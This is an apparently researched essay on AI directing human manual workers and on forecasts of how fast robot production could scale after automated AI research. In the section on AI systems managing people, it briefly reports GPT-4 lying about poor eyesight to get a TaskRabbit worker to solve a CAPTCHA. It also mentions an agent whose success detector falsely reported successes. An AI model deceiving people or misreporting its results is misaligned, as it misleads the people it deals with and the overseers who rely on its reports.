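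If an AI model handled some of the requests that now go to remote operators, robots would rarely have to wait for help with them. A company with enough computing power can start another copy of the model whenever a robot needs help, but it can't hire another operator for one busy minute. However, the risk of many robots failing at once would grow, because every copy of the model is likely to misjudge an unfamiliar can in the same way, whereas human operators make different mistakes.

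A model's speed determines which of the human operators' jobs it can take over. GPT-6.2 Astra takes ten seconds per move, a hundred times the 100 ms limit for precise remote work, so it is too slow to fully control a robot handling anything that moves or slips. It can still send a shelf-stocking robot an instruction, such as to grasp a fallen can from the other side, and leave the robot's own policy to carry it out.

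Human pilots are also still much cheaper for such jobs. An operator in Manila who earns $2 an hour and handles 25 failures an hour costs eight cents per failure. Toropov paid about $5 per episode when Astra controlled a robot live, so that price would have to fall about sixtyfold to match the operator's. In a country where pilots earn $20 an hour, a sixfold fall would be enough.

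## AI directing human workers

In AI-directed labour, people do physical work by following an AI's step-by-step instructions. An AI model that is too slow to control a robot's fingers is often fast enough to give these instructions. The person's reflexes take care of grip and balance, and nobody has to build a robot. Premise 4 of the argument for fast progress relies on this kind of labour.

### How the loop works

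Suppose a robot factory hires an inexperienced worker to assemble robot wrists. The worker wears a headset holding a smartphone that serves as camera, microphone and earpiece.

1. The phone sends images, the worker's voice and the sounds of the workshop to the AI.
2. The AI compares them with its plan of the job. It works out which step the worker has reached, where the parts are and what can happen next. A bearing has to go in before the cover, for instance.
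3. It gives one instruction, such as "press the silver bearing into the housing with the lettering facing you".
4. The worker does it.
5. The AI checks the result. If the bearing is in backwards, it has to speak up before the cover hides the mistake. If a hand blocks the view, it asks the worker to turn the part or confirm the step.

*ProcAgent* (2026) describes an assembly guide that runs on one small computer without an internet connection. Its designers concluded that, besides perceiving the work accurately, the system had to determine which steps were allowed, when a visual check was necessary and when to leave the decision to the worker.

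It is hard for an AI to time its corrections well. In one test from *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for real-time assistants, a user asks the assistant to watch them build a toy and correct mistakes in time. The user fits a digger's arm backwards 22 seconds in, and the assistant has five seconds to point it out. In this example, the model DuplexOmni commented on the starting position within the first second and produced nothing more. This is one failure by one model, but a worker relying on it would have kept building with the arm on backwards.

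### From a burger restaurant to a tenfold estimate

In Marshall Brain's 2003 story *Manna*, software on a PC directs the staff of a fast-food restaurant through headsets. A worker cleaning the toilets hears one instruction at a time and says "OK" after each, and the software later sends a colleague to inspect the work. Performance nearly doubles. The chain then dismisses more than 3,000 of its better-paid staff, mostly managers, and keeps the people who cook the burgers. The headsets later spread to building sites and hospitals.

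Burger King, a real burger chain, has since begun testing headsets that can recite recipes, alert managers when stock is low and track how friendly employees are to customers (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). These functions fall well short of directing a worker through every task.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Carl Shulman used this idea to forecast how much output could rise. He argued that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their paid time looking at things or deciding what to change, and relatively little moving their hands. An AI could do the looking and deciding, and office workers could join the manual workforce. On what he called a naive view, raising typical workers worldwide towards rich-country productivity would multiply their output by five or ten.

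In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman applied the argument to chip factories. He said chip companies struggle to expand their workforce quickly because, although there are enough people, too few have the necessary skills and training.

Shulman noted that his naive view leaves out the time it takes to build new tools for the workers. This is a large omission, because much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from equipment. A farm labourer with a hoe and perfect advice still can't till as much land as one with a tractor.

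Davidson and Hadshar gave the most explicit estimate in a 2025 piece for Forethought, which they called a rough research note. They think AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. They give no date, but say the change could in principle happen "quite quickly", depending on regulation and how well people adapt. A tenfold rise over five years would require physical output to grow by 58% a year.

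### The estimate, factor by factor

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. The last column of the table shows what happens with more cautious assumptions.

| Source of the gain | Their factor | Their evidence | Cautious assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.25 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | 1.7 |
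| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers could switch to manual jobs | 1.3 |
| Product | 12, rounded to 10 | | 2.8 |

**More productive workers.** In one study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of workers' output was a fifth of the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study gives 1.9. Only about one worker in 740 is that good, and AI would have to bring everybody up to that level or slightly beyond to double output. Bringing everybody up to the level that one worker in six now reaches would multiply output by only 1.2 to 1.3.

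**Better-run organisations.** Three papers imply that raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations here instead of three because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. But a well-run firm is productive partly because its workers make few mistakes and rarely wait for instructions, so multiplying this factor by the previous one counts some of the gain twice.

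If 60% of a workforce already does manual jobs, moving everyone else into them would multiply the number of manual workers by only about 1.7 (1/0.6). The number could double only where at least half the workforce now does something else, which is more plausible in rich countries than in the world as a whole. Some people with savings or state support would also refuse to switch.

Extra workers need machines and materials too. A standard way to model this is

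output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is the quantity of machines and buildings, L is labour adjusted for its productivity, and A is how well firms combine the two. Davidson and Hadshar's figures for workers multiply L by four. If K stays fixed, that raises output by a factor of only 2.3, and the total gain falls from 12 to about seven. The cautious gain falls from 2.8 to 2.3. Night shifts would reduce this loss, because the extra workers could use machines that now stand idle.

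A 2.3-fold increase in physical output would still be extraordinary, but it would resemble a few decades of ordinary growth more than a new kind of economy.

### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, objected that the bell-curve assumption determines the result. If productivity is fat-tailed, extremely good workers are much more common than a bell curve implies, and copying them would bring a far larger gain. His objection suggests that the estimate is too low.

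The estimate depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Elsewhere in their note, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that measured performance in dollars. Workers one, two and three standard deviations up were 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median, respectively. Replacing the first factor of two with 25 would raise the estimate from tenfold to 150-fold.

Manheim noted in his objection that most productivity studies measure kinds of performance that cannot have a fat-tailed distribution. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find a bell curve even when they measure output objectively, and that clearly skewed distributions appear mainly in elite knowledge work.

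Todd's reply is more convincing for repetitive handwork, since no bricklayer lays 25 times as many bricks as the average one. In repair work, though, one technician may find in ten minutes a fault that takes another a week. The better technician's advantage is mostly knowledge, which an AI could pass on. If a few manual workers are far more productive than the rest, diagnosis is a likely place to find them, and AI direction could then raise maintenance output by much more than a factor of two.

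### Trials in assembly and maintenance

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends judging guidance for workers by completion time, rework, first-pass quality and workload. In the available trials, guidance has improved quality more than speed.

*Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent trial. It tested a headset that films the user's workspace and generates pictures and videos of the next step, showing the user's own materials. Twenty-four people each did four tasks, such as shaping red-bean mochi and arranging a bouquet, two with the generated guidance and two with pictures and videos prepared in advance.

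| | Prepared guidance | Generated guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 86.6 out of 100 | 92.8 out of 100 |
| Time to confirm that a step was complete | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total time, relative to prepared guidance | 1 | 0.99 |

People judged sooner that they had finished a step, but they did the physical work no faster. Everyone in the trial had some guidance, so it doesn't show how much either kind would help compared with no guidance.

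The generated pictures were also unreliable. Users noticed something wrong or mismatched in 26 of 48 trials with generated guidance, though also in 21 of 48 with prepared guidance. When laying a table, 6 of 12 people placed the dessert spoon and fork correctly with generated guidance, compared with 10 of 12 with prepared guidance. One participant treated the generated picture as an exact standard and became nervous whenever the real scene differed from it.

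Smaller studies had similar results. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) tested eight participants and found that the overall score was highest with full guidance, but that guidance had no effect on completion time or the number of failed stages. In a 2009 maintenance trial, Steven Henderson and Steven Feiner of Columbia University gave six military mechanics a headset that pointed to the next part inside an armoured vehicle's turret. The mechanics found each part in about half the time they needed with instructions on a screen, but they didn't finish the work significantly faster.

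Workers do much worse when they can't check the AI's instructions. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied blind people assembling and operating household products with AI-generated instructions. They did fewer than half of the steps correctly without human help. The scoring counted every step after an error as wrong, which is harsh but realistic for assembly, where putting one side of a shelf on upside down can spoil the steps that follow.

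### Trials in medical scanning

Heart ultrasound is the best-tested case of an AI guiding an untrained person through a manual task. The operator presses a probe against the patient's chest, and a slight tilt can determine whether the image is usable. The software recognises what is in view, suggests how to move the probe and saves a clip when the image is good enough.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients after a short course. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* reports another trial, in which an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned the same 240 patients. Cardiologists who didn't know who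 had made each scan found no significant difference in the main assessments.

Results in ordinary practice have been worse. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* followed nurses, health workers and doctors in rural and remote communities, who trained online and spent one day in a laboratory. They obtained diagnostic images in 72% of attempts from one position on the chest and 55% from another. The odds of a good scan were nearly four times as high for doctors as for the other staff, and nearly three times as high from the 11th scan onwards as in the first ten. The same software was available throughout, so the staff evidently gained something from practice that they did not get from the instructions.

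*Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, a small trial of heart ultrasound, suggests that AI guidance may even help skilled people more than novices. The 14 novices had received only 20 minutes of teaching. A companion study of abdominal scans, *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit*, found no immediate gain.

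Guided novices can also be slow. In *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices*, a 2020 study, first-semester medical students took two and a half to four minutes to capture each view, significantly longer than an expert. A factory paying by the hour might not accept that delay, though a clinic with no expert would.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

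In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks.

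One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Videos show hand movements much better than written answers can.

The trial is strong evidence that a chatbot doesn't turn a novice into a technician, but weaker evidence against AI-directed labour, because the AI didn't direct anyone. Participants decided when to ask for help and sent an average of 23 messages a day, about one every ten minutes. An AI that watched the bench continuously might give several instructions a minute and notice mistakes that a novice wouldn't think to ask about. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were much less capable than those of December 2026.

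Skilled people can already do laboratory work under an AI's direction. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a project in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a protocol, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model proposed further changes. The scientists already had the manual skill that Hong and colleagues' novices lacked.

### What instructions can't pass on

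Some skills, such as welding, are hard to direct in words because the instructions can arrive too late. A beginner might move the torch at 20 inches a minute, or 8.5 mm a second. If saying "tilt it left" takes a second and the welder takes another fifth of a second to react, the torch will have moved a centimetre along the seam.

A display can give feedback faster than speech can. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) built a headset into a welding helmet and tracked the torch 90 times a second. Coloured signals beside the torch showed when its speed, angles or distance from the metal left the target range. Twenty-four people new to welding each trained once with the headset and once with videos, in an order that varied between them, and then welded without help.

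In the first unaided test, people who had trained with the headset controlled the torch better than those who had watched videos, and they had also improved faster during training. Most of the gain was in speed and one of the angles, with no significant gain in distance. The trial shows that a machine can coach some hand skill, although each person still had to weld 28 practice lines with each method. It doesn't show that the novices could do a paid welding job, because Xu and colleagues scored the movement of the torch and not the strength of the weld.

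Coaching helps less with strength and stamina. No instruction enables someone to lift a 60 kg gearbox alone, though an AI could tell them to fetch a hoist or a colleague. Instructions also can't keep a tired worker from slowing down after six hours.

The AI may also lack some of the knowledge. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee pointed out that thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories know things that aren't in any textbook, such as which settings keep a particular machine from developing a certain fault. He thought it might take decades to restart the factories if those people disappeared. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, or that a very capable AI would work it out by experiment (Cotra and Lee). Continuous recordings from workers' headsets would help with the training, but the experts would have to cooperate.

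### One hour of assembly

Consider the new worker assembling wrists again. The times below are assumptions, and the AI's guidance is perfect.

| Minutes per wrist | New worker with a manual | New worker with AI | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands at work | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Reading, listening or deciding | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Waiting for help | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Redoing mistakes | 10 | 0 | 1 |
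| Total | 60 | 33 | 24 |

The AI makes the new worker 1.8 times as productive without making their hands any faster. That is close to Davidson and Hadshar's factor of two, but the experienced worker is still much more productive.

If manual work takes up a share h of a job's time, eliminating the rest speeds up the job by at most a factor of 1/h. Here h is a half, so the limit is 2. The limit would be 10 for a technician who spends 90% of the day looking for faults, but only 1.25 for someone who spends 80% of a shift packing boxes. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for skilled work that involves a lot of thinking, and weakest for the repetitive jobs many people associate with factories.

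The idle time also let the worker rest. The new worker's hands were busy for four hours of an eight-hour shift with a manual, but would be busy for more than seven with AI guidance. If the worker then needed ten minutes of rest in every hour, the gain would fall from a factor of 1.8 to 1.5.

### AI systems that hire and manage people

AI systems have already had people do tasks for them, though mostly in tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators had it ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

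In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves at its request. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Claude also once promised to deliver goods in person. It had no trouble getting people to do the physical work, but its business judgement was poor.

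Many people already work under algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, sets the pace or monitors performance. This software is usually much simpler than a general-purpose model. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse belonging to the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Half the workers received their lists of items to collect from a machine and half from a person. The same rule determined the lists in both groups, but the workers who received them from the machine considered the process fairer and worked about 16 to 18% more efficiently.

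Workers don't always follow the software's instructions. In another Alibaba experiment, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that packers departed from them for 5.8% of packages, often by choosing a larger box. When the researchers changed the software to anticipate this, packing time for the packages most likely to cause trouble fell by 4.5%. These gains are valuable to a warehouse but far from a doubling. Warehouses had already cut much of their idle time, which left less for software to save.

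Software can also speed up work by making it more dangerous. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported that the time limit for a three-kilometre food delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders told the magazine that they ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet such limits. A system that learns from how fast people work may set even shorter limits when workers save time by taking dangerous shortcuts.

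Amazon's American warehouses are the best-known example of close monitoring. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated from official records that these warehouses had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2021, about twice the rate at other warehouses. The coalition campaigns against Amazon's working practices, and the comparison can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of robots, long shifts or the type of goods. But the higher injury rate is consistent with the calculation in the wrist example, where removing pauses nearly doubled the load on the worker's hands.

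### Who would wear the headset

Lee thinks a society in which an AI directs people through cameras and earpieces could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted help at the bench, but mostly from an AI that stayed in the background unless they were about to make a critical error. One didn't want to lose the chance to do the work herself.

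Higher pay would persuade many people to accept direction from AI. If it made a worker twice as productive, an employer could raise wages by half and still earn more from that worker. But the same technology weakens workers' bargaining power, because an employer who can make any newcomer useful on the first day has less reason to keep any particular worker.

High turnover would limit the gains. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's turnover among hourly workers was about 150% a year even before the pandemic. At that rate, the average job lasts about eight months. An AI could repeat its instructions to each newcomer at almost no cost, but every newcomer would still be slow at the manual work at first. In the wrist example, a factory whose workers left before they became quick would remain at 33 minutes per wrist instead of approaching 24.

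Laws also limit the pressure that software may put on workers. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to disclose their quotas to workers, and has banned quotas that prevent people from taking breaks or using the toilet. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules under which only a person may decide to dismiss someone who works through a digital platform. The rules also forbid platforms to use automated systems that put undue pressure on workers. An AI model isn't a legal person, so if a worker loses a finger by following a bad instruction from one, the employer and the software supplier may dispute who is liable.

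Protections for workers managed by software vary from country to country. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage in an industrial explosion. One obvious source of that advantage would be their power to order people into factories, with fewer limits on using software to manage them.

The global labour force has more than 3.5 billion people. One in a thousand of them would make 3.5 million workers, 35 times the 100,000 humanoid robots that Chinese factories were expected to build in 2026. A company that wanted to build robots quickly could hire that many workers long before it could manufacture as many robots.

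The difficulty is having people in the right places. Cotra suggested that an economy run by AI might get by with thousands of human workers if it also had millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more workers, perhaps tens of millions, because small jobs that only people can do, such as climbing a telephone pole or working on site at a mine in Chile, are scattered across the world.

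## Estimates of the delay between automated research and capable robots

Estimates of how long an AI-run economy would go on needing those workers range from months to half a century. Much of the spread comes from where forecasters start and stop the clock. Splitting the delay after automated research into parts puts them on the same scale:

delay = R + F + n × T

R is how long automated researchers take to develop a robot that can do most manual work. F is how long it takes to get the first large factories running. T is how long the number of robots then takes to double, and n is the number of doublings. Going from 100,000 robots, roughly China's expected output of humanoids in 2026, to 100 million takes ten doublings.

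Most of the forecasters' calculations concern T, and they agree about it more than they seem to. The argument for fast progress depends much more on R, but few of them give a number for it.

### How fast robots could multiply

In Forethought's model of an industrial explosion, AI-directed labour gives way to fully autonomous robot factories. Together, the factories would make all the machines they need, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of those machines wouldn't look like people. In the final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. Small things are quicker to make, which is one reason bacteria multiply faster than animals.

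Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid growth in robotics to start later and go more slowly than rapid growth in AI abilities. They think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even from a perfect design.

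Their clock starts when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They then estimate T in two ways:

- US manufacturing produces about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of physical capital, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI would bring this down to a year or less.
- A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night under expert direction would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a factory that normally has ten years to earn back its cost would have only one if robots doubled yearly, and building in a hurry costs more. Those corrections raise T to one or two years, and saving the wages of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one.

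Elsewhere in the same appendix they write "a few years", which fits the historical record better. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years to double.

Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from other industries' learning curves that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, ten doublings take 5.4 years instead of ten. They take 7.5 years if it halves after every five doublings, and two years if it halves after every one. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as a lower limit on the doubling time, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

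Binder arrived at a similar T from much more detailed data. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with data on their equipment. From these he calculated how fast an economy could grow if it needed no human workers and reinvested everything. With only one product, the formula would be

g = (1 − a − d) / b

where g is the yearly growth rate. Each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and *d* dollars of worn-out equipment, and requires *b* dollars of machines and buildings. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.7 (invented values), g is 0.57 and output doubles every 1.2 years. Binder solved the same problem for all the industries at once.

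Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series behind his estimate, adds one complication at a time. The figures below assume factories run around the clock, with realistic downtime for maintenance.

| Complication added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
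| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume some of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

At today's operating hours, the figure in the last row would be about three years. Binder wrote in an August 2026 essay that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but his earlier table shows the doubling time rising from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's hours. Either doubling time would still mean far faster growth than any economy has had.

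Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* redesigns production for robots, for example by dropping offices and driver's cabs, and shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months. Construction delays limit how much further it can fall. If new equipment starts working only after L years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ × e^(−g × L)

where g₀ is the rate without any delay. With a delay of six months, doubling g₀ from 0.8 to 1.6 raises g only from 0.6 to 0.98.

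Lee is much more sceptical about robots, but his forecast implies a similar T. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked him to imagine that 1,000 robots were made in one year, 2,000 the next and 4,000 the year after. If production kept doubling every year, the total would pass 100 million in the 17th year and a billion in the 20th. The number of robots in Lee's slow scenario therefore doubles about as fast as in Binder's industrial explosion.

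### Getting the first factories running

Today's economy makes too few machines to start growing at Binder's maximum rate. In part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he models the transition and finds that machinery output doubles within months, because so little of the economy makes machinery now. Electricity takes four to five years to double and about half as long to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

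The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into automated production, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Everything that automated production makes is reinvested, so a small initial investment soon catches up with a larger one.

Binder counts the time to build things but leaves out order backlogs. That makes sense for a mature robot economy, whose suppliers would have grown along with it. The first robot makers would have to join existing queues, such as the reported 14-month wait for roller screws. A commenter suggested that advanced chips might be too hard to scale up every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, though he had not studied them in detail.

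*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has the factories running much sooner. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones for robot production in February 2028. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Output is on course to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028 in this ending, and reaches that level by the end of 2028 in the other.

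The million includes driverless vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids. It is still a very large number, since China is expected to make an average of only about 8,000 humanoids a month in 2026.

The scenario acknowledges that no industry has ever converted its factories so quickly. It argues that superintelligent AI could make this possible by directing each worker by phone while following up with every supplier. It cites, "with a massive grain of salt", a claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. A data centre mostly holds many copies of equipment that already exists, so Ford's Willow Run bomber plant is probably a better comparison. Willow Run took roughly three years to reach full production, though Ford had to build the plant first.

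Binder's model gives some reason to doubt that conversion would help much. In the model, reusing existing buildings and machines brings the doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most, because most of them are still in use or are houses and shops. But this result is for the whole economy, and a few converted car plants could make a large difference to the first million robots.

In a comment on Inference Magazine's essay, the blogger Dynomight described a slower sequence. When superintelligent AI arrives, there are too few robots and their hardware isn't good enough, so people have to build the factories and do the physical part of the research. Better robots then lead to more energy, factories and research, and this loop speeds up until it no longer needs people. Dynomight expects a substantial delay because people take years to build factories and power plants.

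Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by scenario co-author Scott Alexander, says sceptics expect a similar loop, which could take decades if AI progress and factory construction both ran into bottlenecks.

Humans also build the first factories in *AI 2027*, so its disagreement with Dynomight is about how fast people can work under AI direction. The trials of AI guidance favour Dynomight, since guidance improved the quality of manual work more than its speed. But those trials didn't cover permits, late deliveries or idle crews, where good coordination might save more time. Binder points out that Tesla's Shanghai factory took only 168 days to build.

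### Developing the first capable robot

Binder's estimate sets R to zero. In the comments on part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete. The article calls today's shortcomings in dexterity and intelligence "straightforwardly solvable" with advanced AI. That claim is very close to premise 3, so his growth rates can't be evidence for it. Davidson and Hadshar's first doubling likewise begins after AI has learned to control robots well.

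Binder argues separately that hardware isn't the bottleneck. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work, but they are weaker evidence about speed. An amputee who welds with a hook also usually has a natural hand.

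*AI 2027* implies that R is very short. In the scenario's table of milestones, AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in August 2027. By May 2028, in the ending with the converted car factories, new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement. A footnote gives three reasons for the speed: AI needs substantially fewer physical experiments than human roboticists, it has excellent simulations, and companies such as Tesla already have large fleets that supply data.

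Those nine months are 39 weeks. In the earlier example of a robot forearm, each revision took 18 weeks even with instant design, so there would be time for only two. In the most optimistic version of that example, with faster parts supply, faster debugging and a single endurance test at the end, there would be time for eight. The scenario therefore requires either very few prototypes or a supply chain far quicker than today's.

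AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts for AI, but not this part of the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Running the whole scenario at 75% speed from its publication would move the dexterous robots from May 2028 to about May 2029. Nobody can yet check the scenario's robot production against events, because it doesn't begin until 2028. The forecasting model leaves out automated hardware research, and its dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

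Cotra and Lee forecast when AI could maintain and expand its own chips, power plants, mines and robots if every human died, counting from the present rather than from when research is automated. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel, and AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her forecast relies on her view that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. She also thinks superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this is possible but could take decades.

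Lee reasons from experience with earlier robots. He says that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. He expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest.

That would delay Cotra's milestone far more than an industrial explosion. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. If machines did 99% of the work, the limit would be 100-fold. The calculation assumes that people can move to wherever the remaining tasks are, which Lee doubts. Even so, his 50-year median is compatible with very rapid growth long before then.

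### Whether automated AI research carries over to robots

Sceptics mainly object that an AI can be superhuman at AI research without being good at much else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models get good at what they practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have only descriptions of the work. Training on descriptions is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist.

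Reed also doubts that AI researchers working only inside a data centre could tell whether they were making progress. They would have to rely on their own tests, and a test becomes less informative once someone optimises for it (Goodhart's law). He cites a coding benchmark whose automatic graders accepted many AI-written fixes, though the software's human maintainers would have rejected almost half of them. He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will come only as fast as companies put AI to work in them, but he gives no dates.

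Robotics already has a clear example of the failure Reed describes, in the agent whose home-made success detector kept reporting false successes. But GPT-6 Astra's results count against the strongest version of his argument, because the model controlled robot arms far better than its predecessor without any known practice on them. Robot tasks also tend to be easier to check than Reed's examples, which include choosing the most useful drone design for Ukraine. For instance, a camera image is usually enough to check whether a cup is in the rack.

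Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert's 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, calls robotics a "slow grind". One obstacle he listed was that different machines need different kinds of commands, so developers would have to turn every control task into language or change the model. Turning control into language has since worked better than he expected, because general-purpose models can write out a target for the gripper. He was also concerned that robots would need some retraining just to maintain their performance, because real machines and their surroundings keep changing, and that concern has held up better.

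An Inference Magazine essay argues that even with perfect simulations and the best possible learning algorithm, present robots couldn't do every task a person can, because their hardware would limit them. How long new hardware would take depends on how much of its design can be done entirely on a computer, and the essay doesn't estimate this. If it is right, R has to include time to invent better skins and muscles as well as time to revise a forearm. But robots could start building more robots well before they could do every human task.

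### Where the accounts disagree

| Question | *AI 2027* | Binder and Forethought | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many physical trials do researchers need? | Substantially fewer than human roboticists | No estimate, since their calculations start after this research | Many. Inference Magazine expects AI to reduce them but not eliminate them, and Reed thinks skill comes only from use in the real world |
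| How good does simulation get? | Excellent, with skills that carry over to real robots | No estimate | Helpful, but no substitute for a month of hard use (Inference Magazine) or for data that doesn't exist (Reed) |
| Is existing hardware good enough? | No, but AI designs better robots within months | Binder says yes. Forethought's first doubling uses today's technology | Only for some tasks (Inference Magazine). Lee doubts today's hands, durability and repair costs |
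| How fast do factories convert? | Within months | Binder finds that conversion saves little time. Forethought expects existing factories to help at first | Dynomight expects new factories to take years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use |

The total delay depends heavily on these answers. If a new hand takes two revisions of 18 weeks each, R is about eight months, and if it takes ten revisions, R is about three and a half years. F could be four months, as in *AI 2027*, or three years, which is how long Ford took to reach an output of one bomber an hour. Ten doublings could take two years with rapid learning or ten years with none. Adding these times gives a rough total delay of three years before there are 100 million robots on the fast assumptions, and 16 or 17 years on the slow ones.

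Slow engineering alone would cause a delay far shorter than Lee's median of 50 years. His median makes more sense if robots need something nobody knows how to make, such as a finger that heals after a cut, or if the last few human jobs are very hard to automate. For the first 100,000 robots, n × T drops out of the sum, and the estimated delay is between one and six and a half years.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Cotra wants a graph of how good robot hands are getting, and to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If no one could, the problem would be a lack of knowledge, not just of customers. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing, because people could redesign other machines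 with bigger knobs for clumsy hands.
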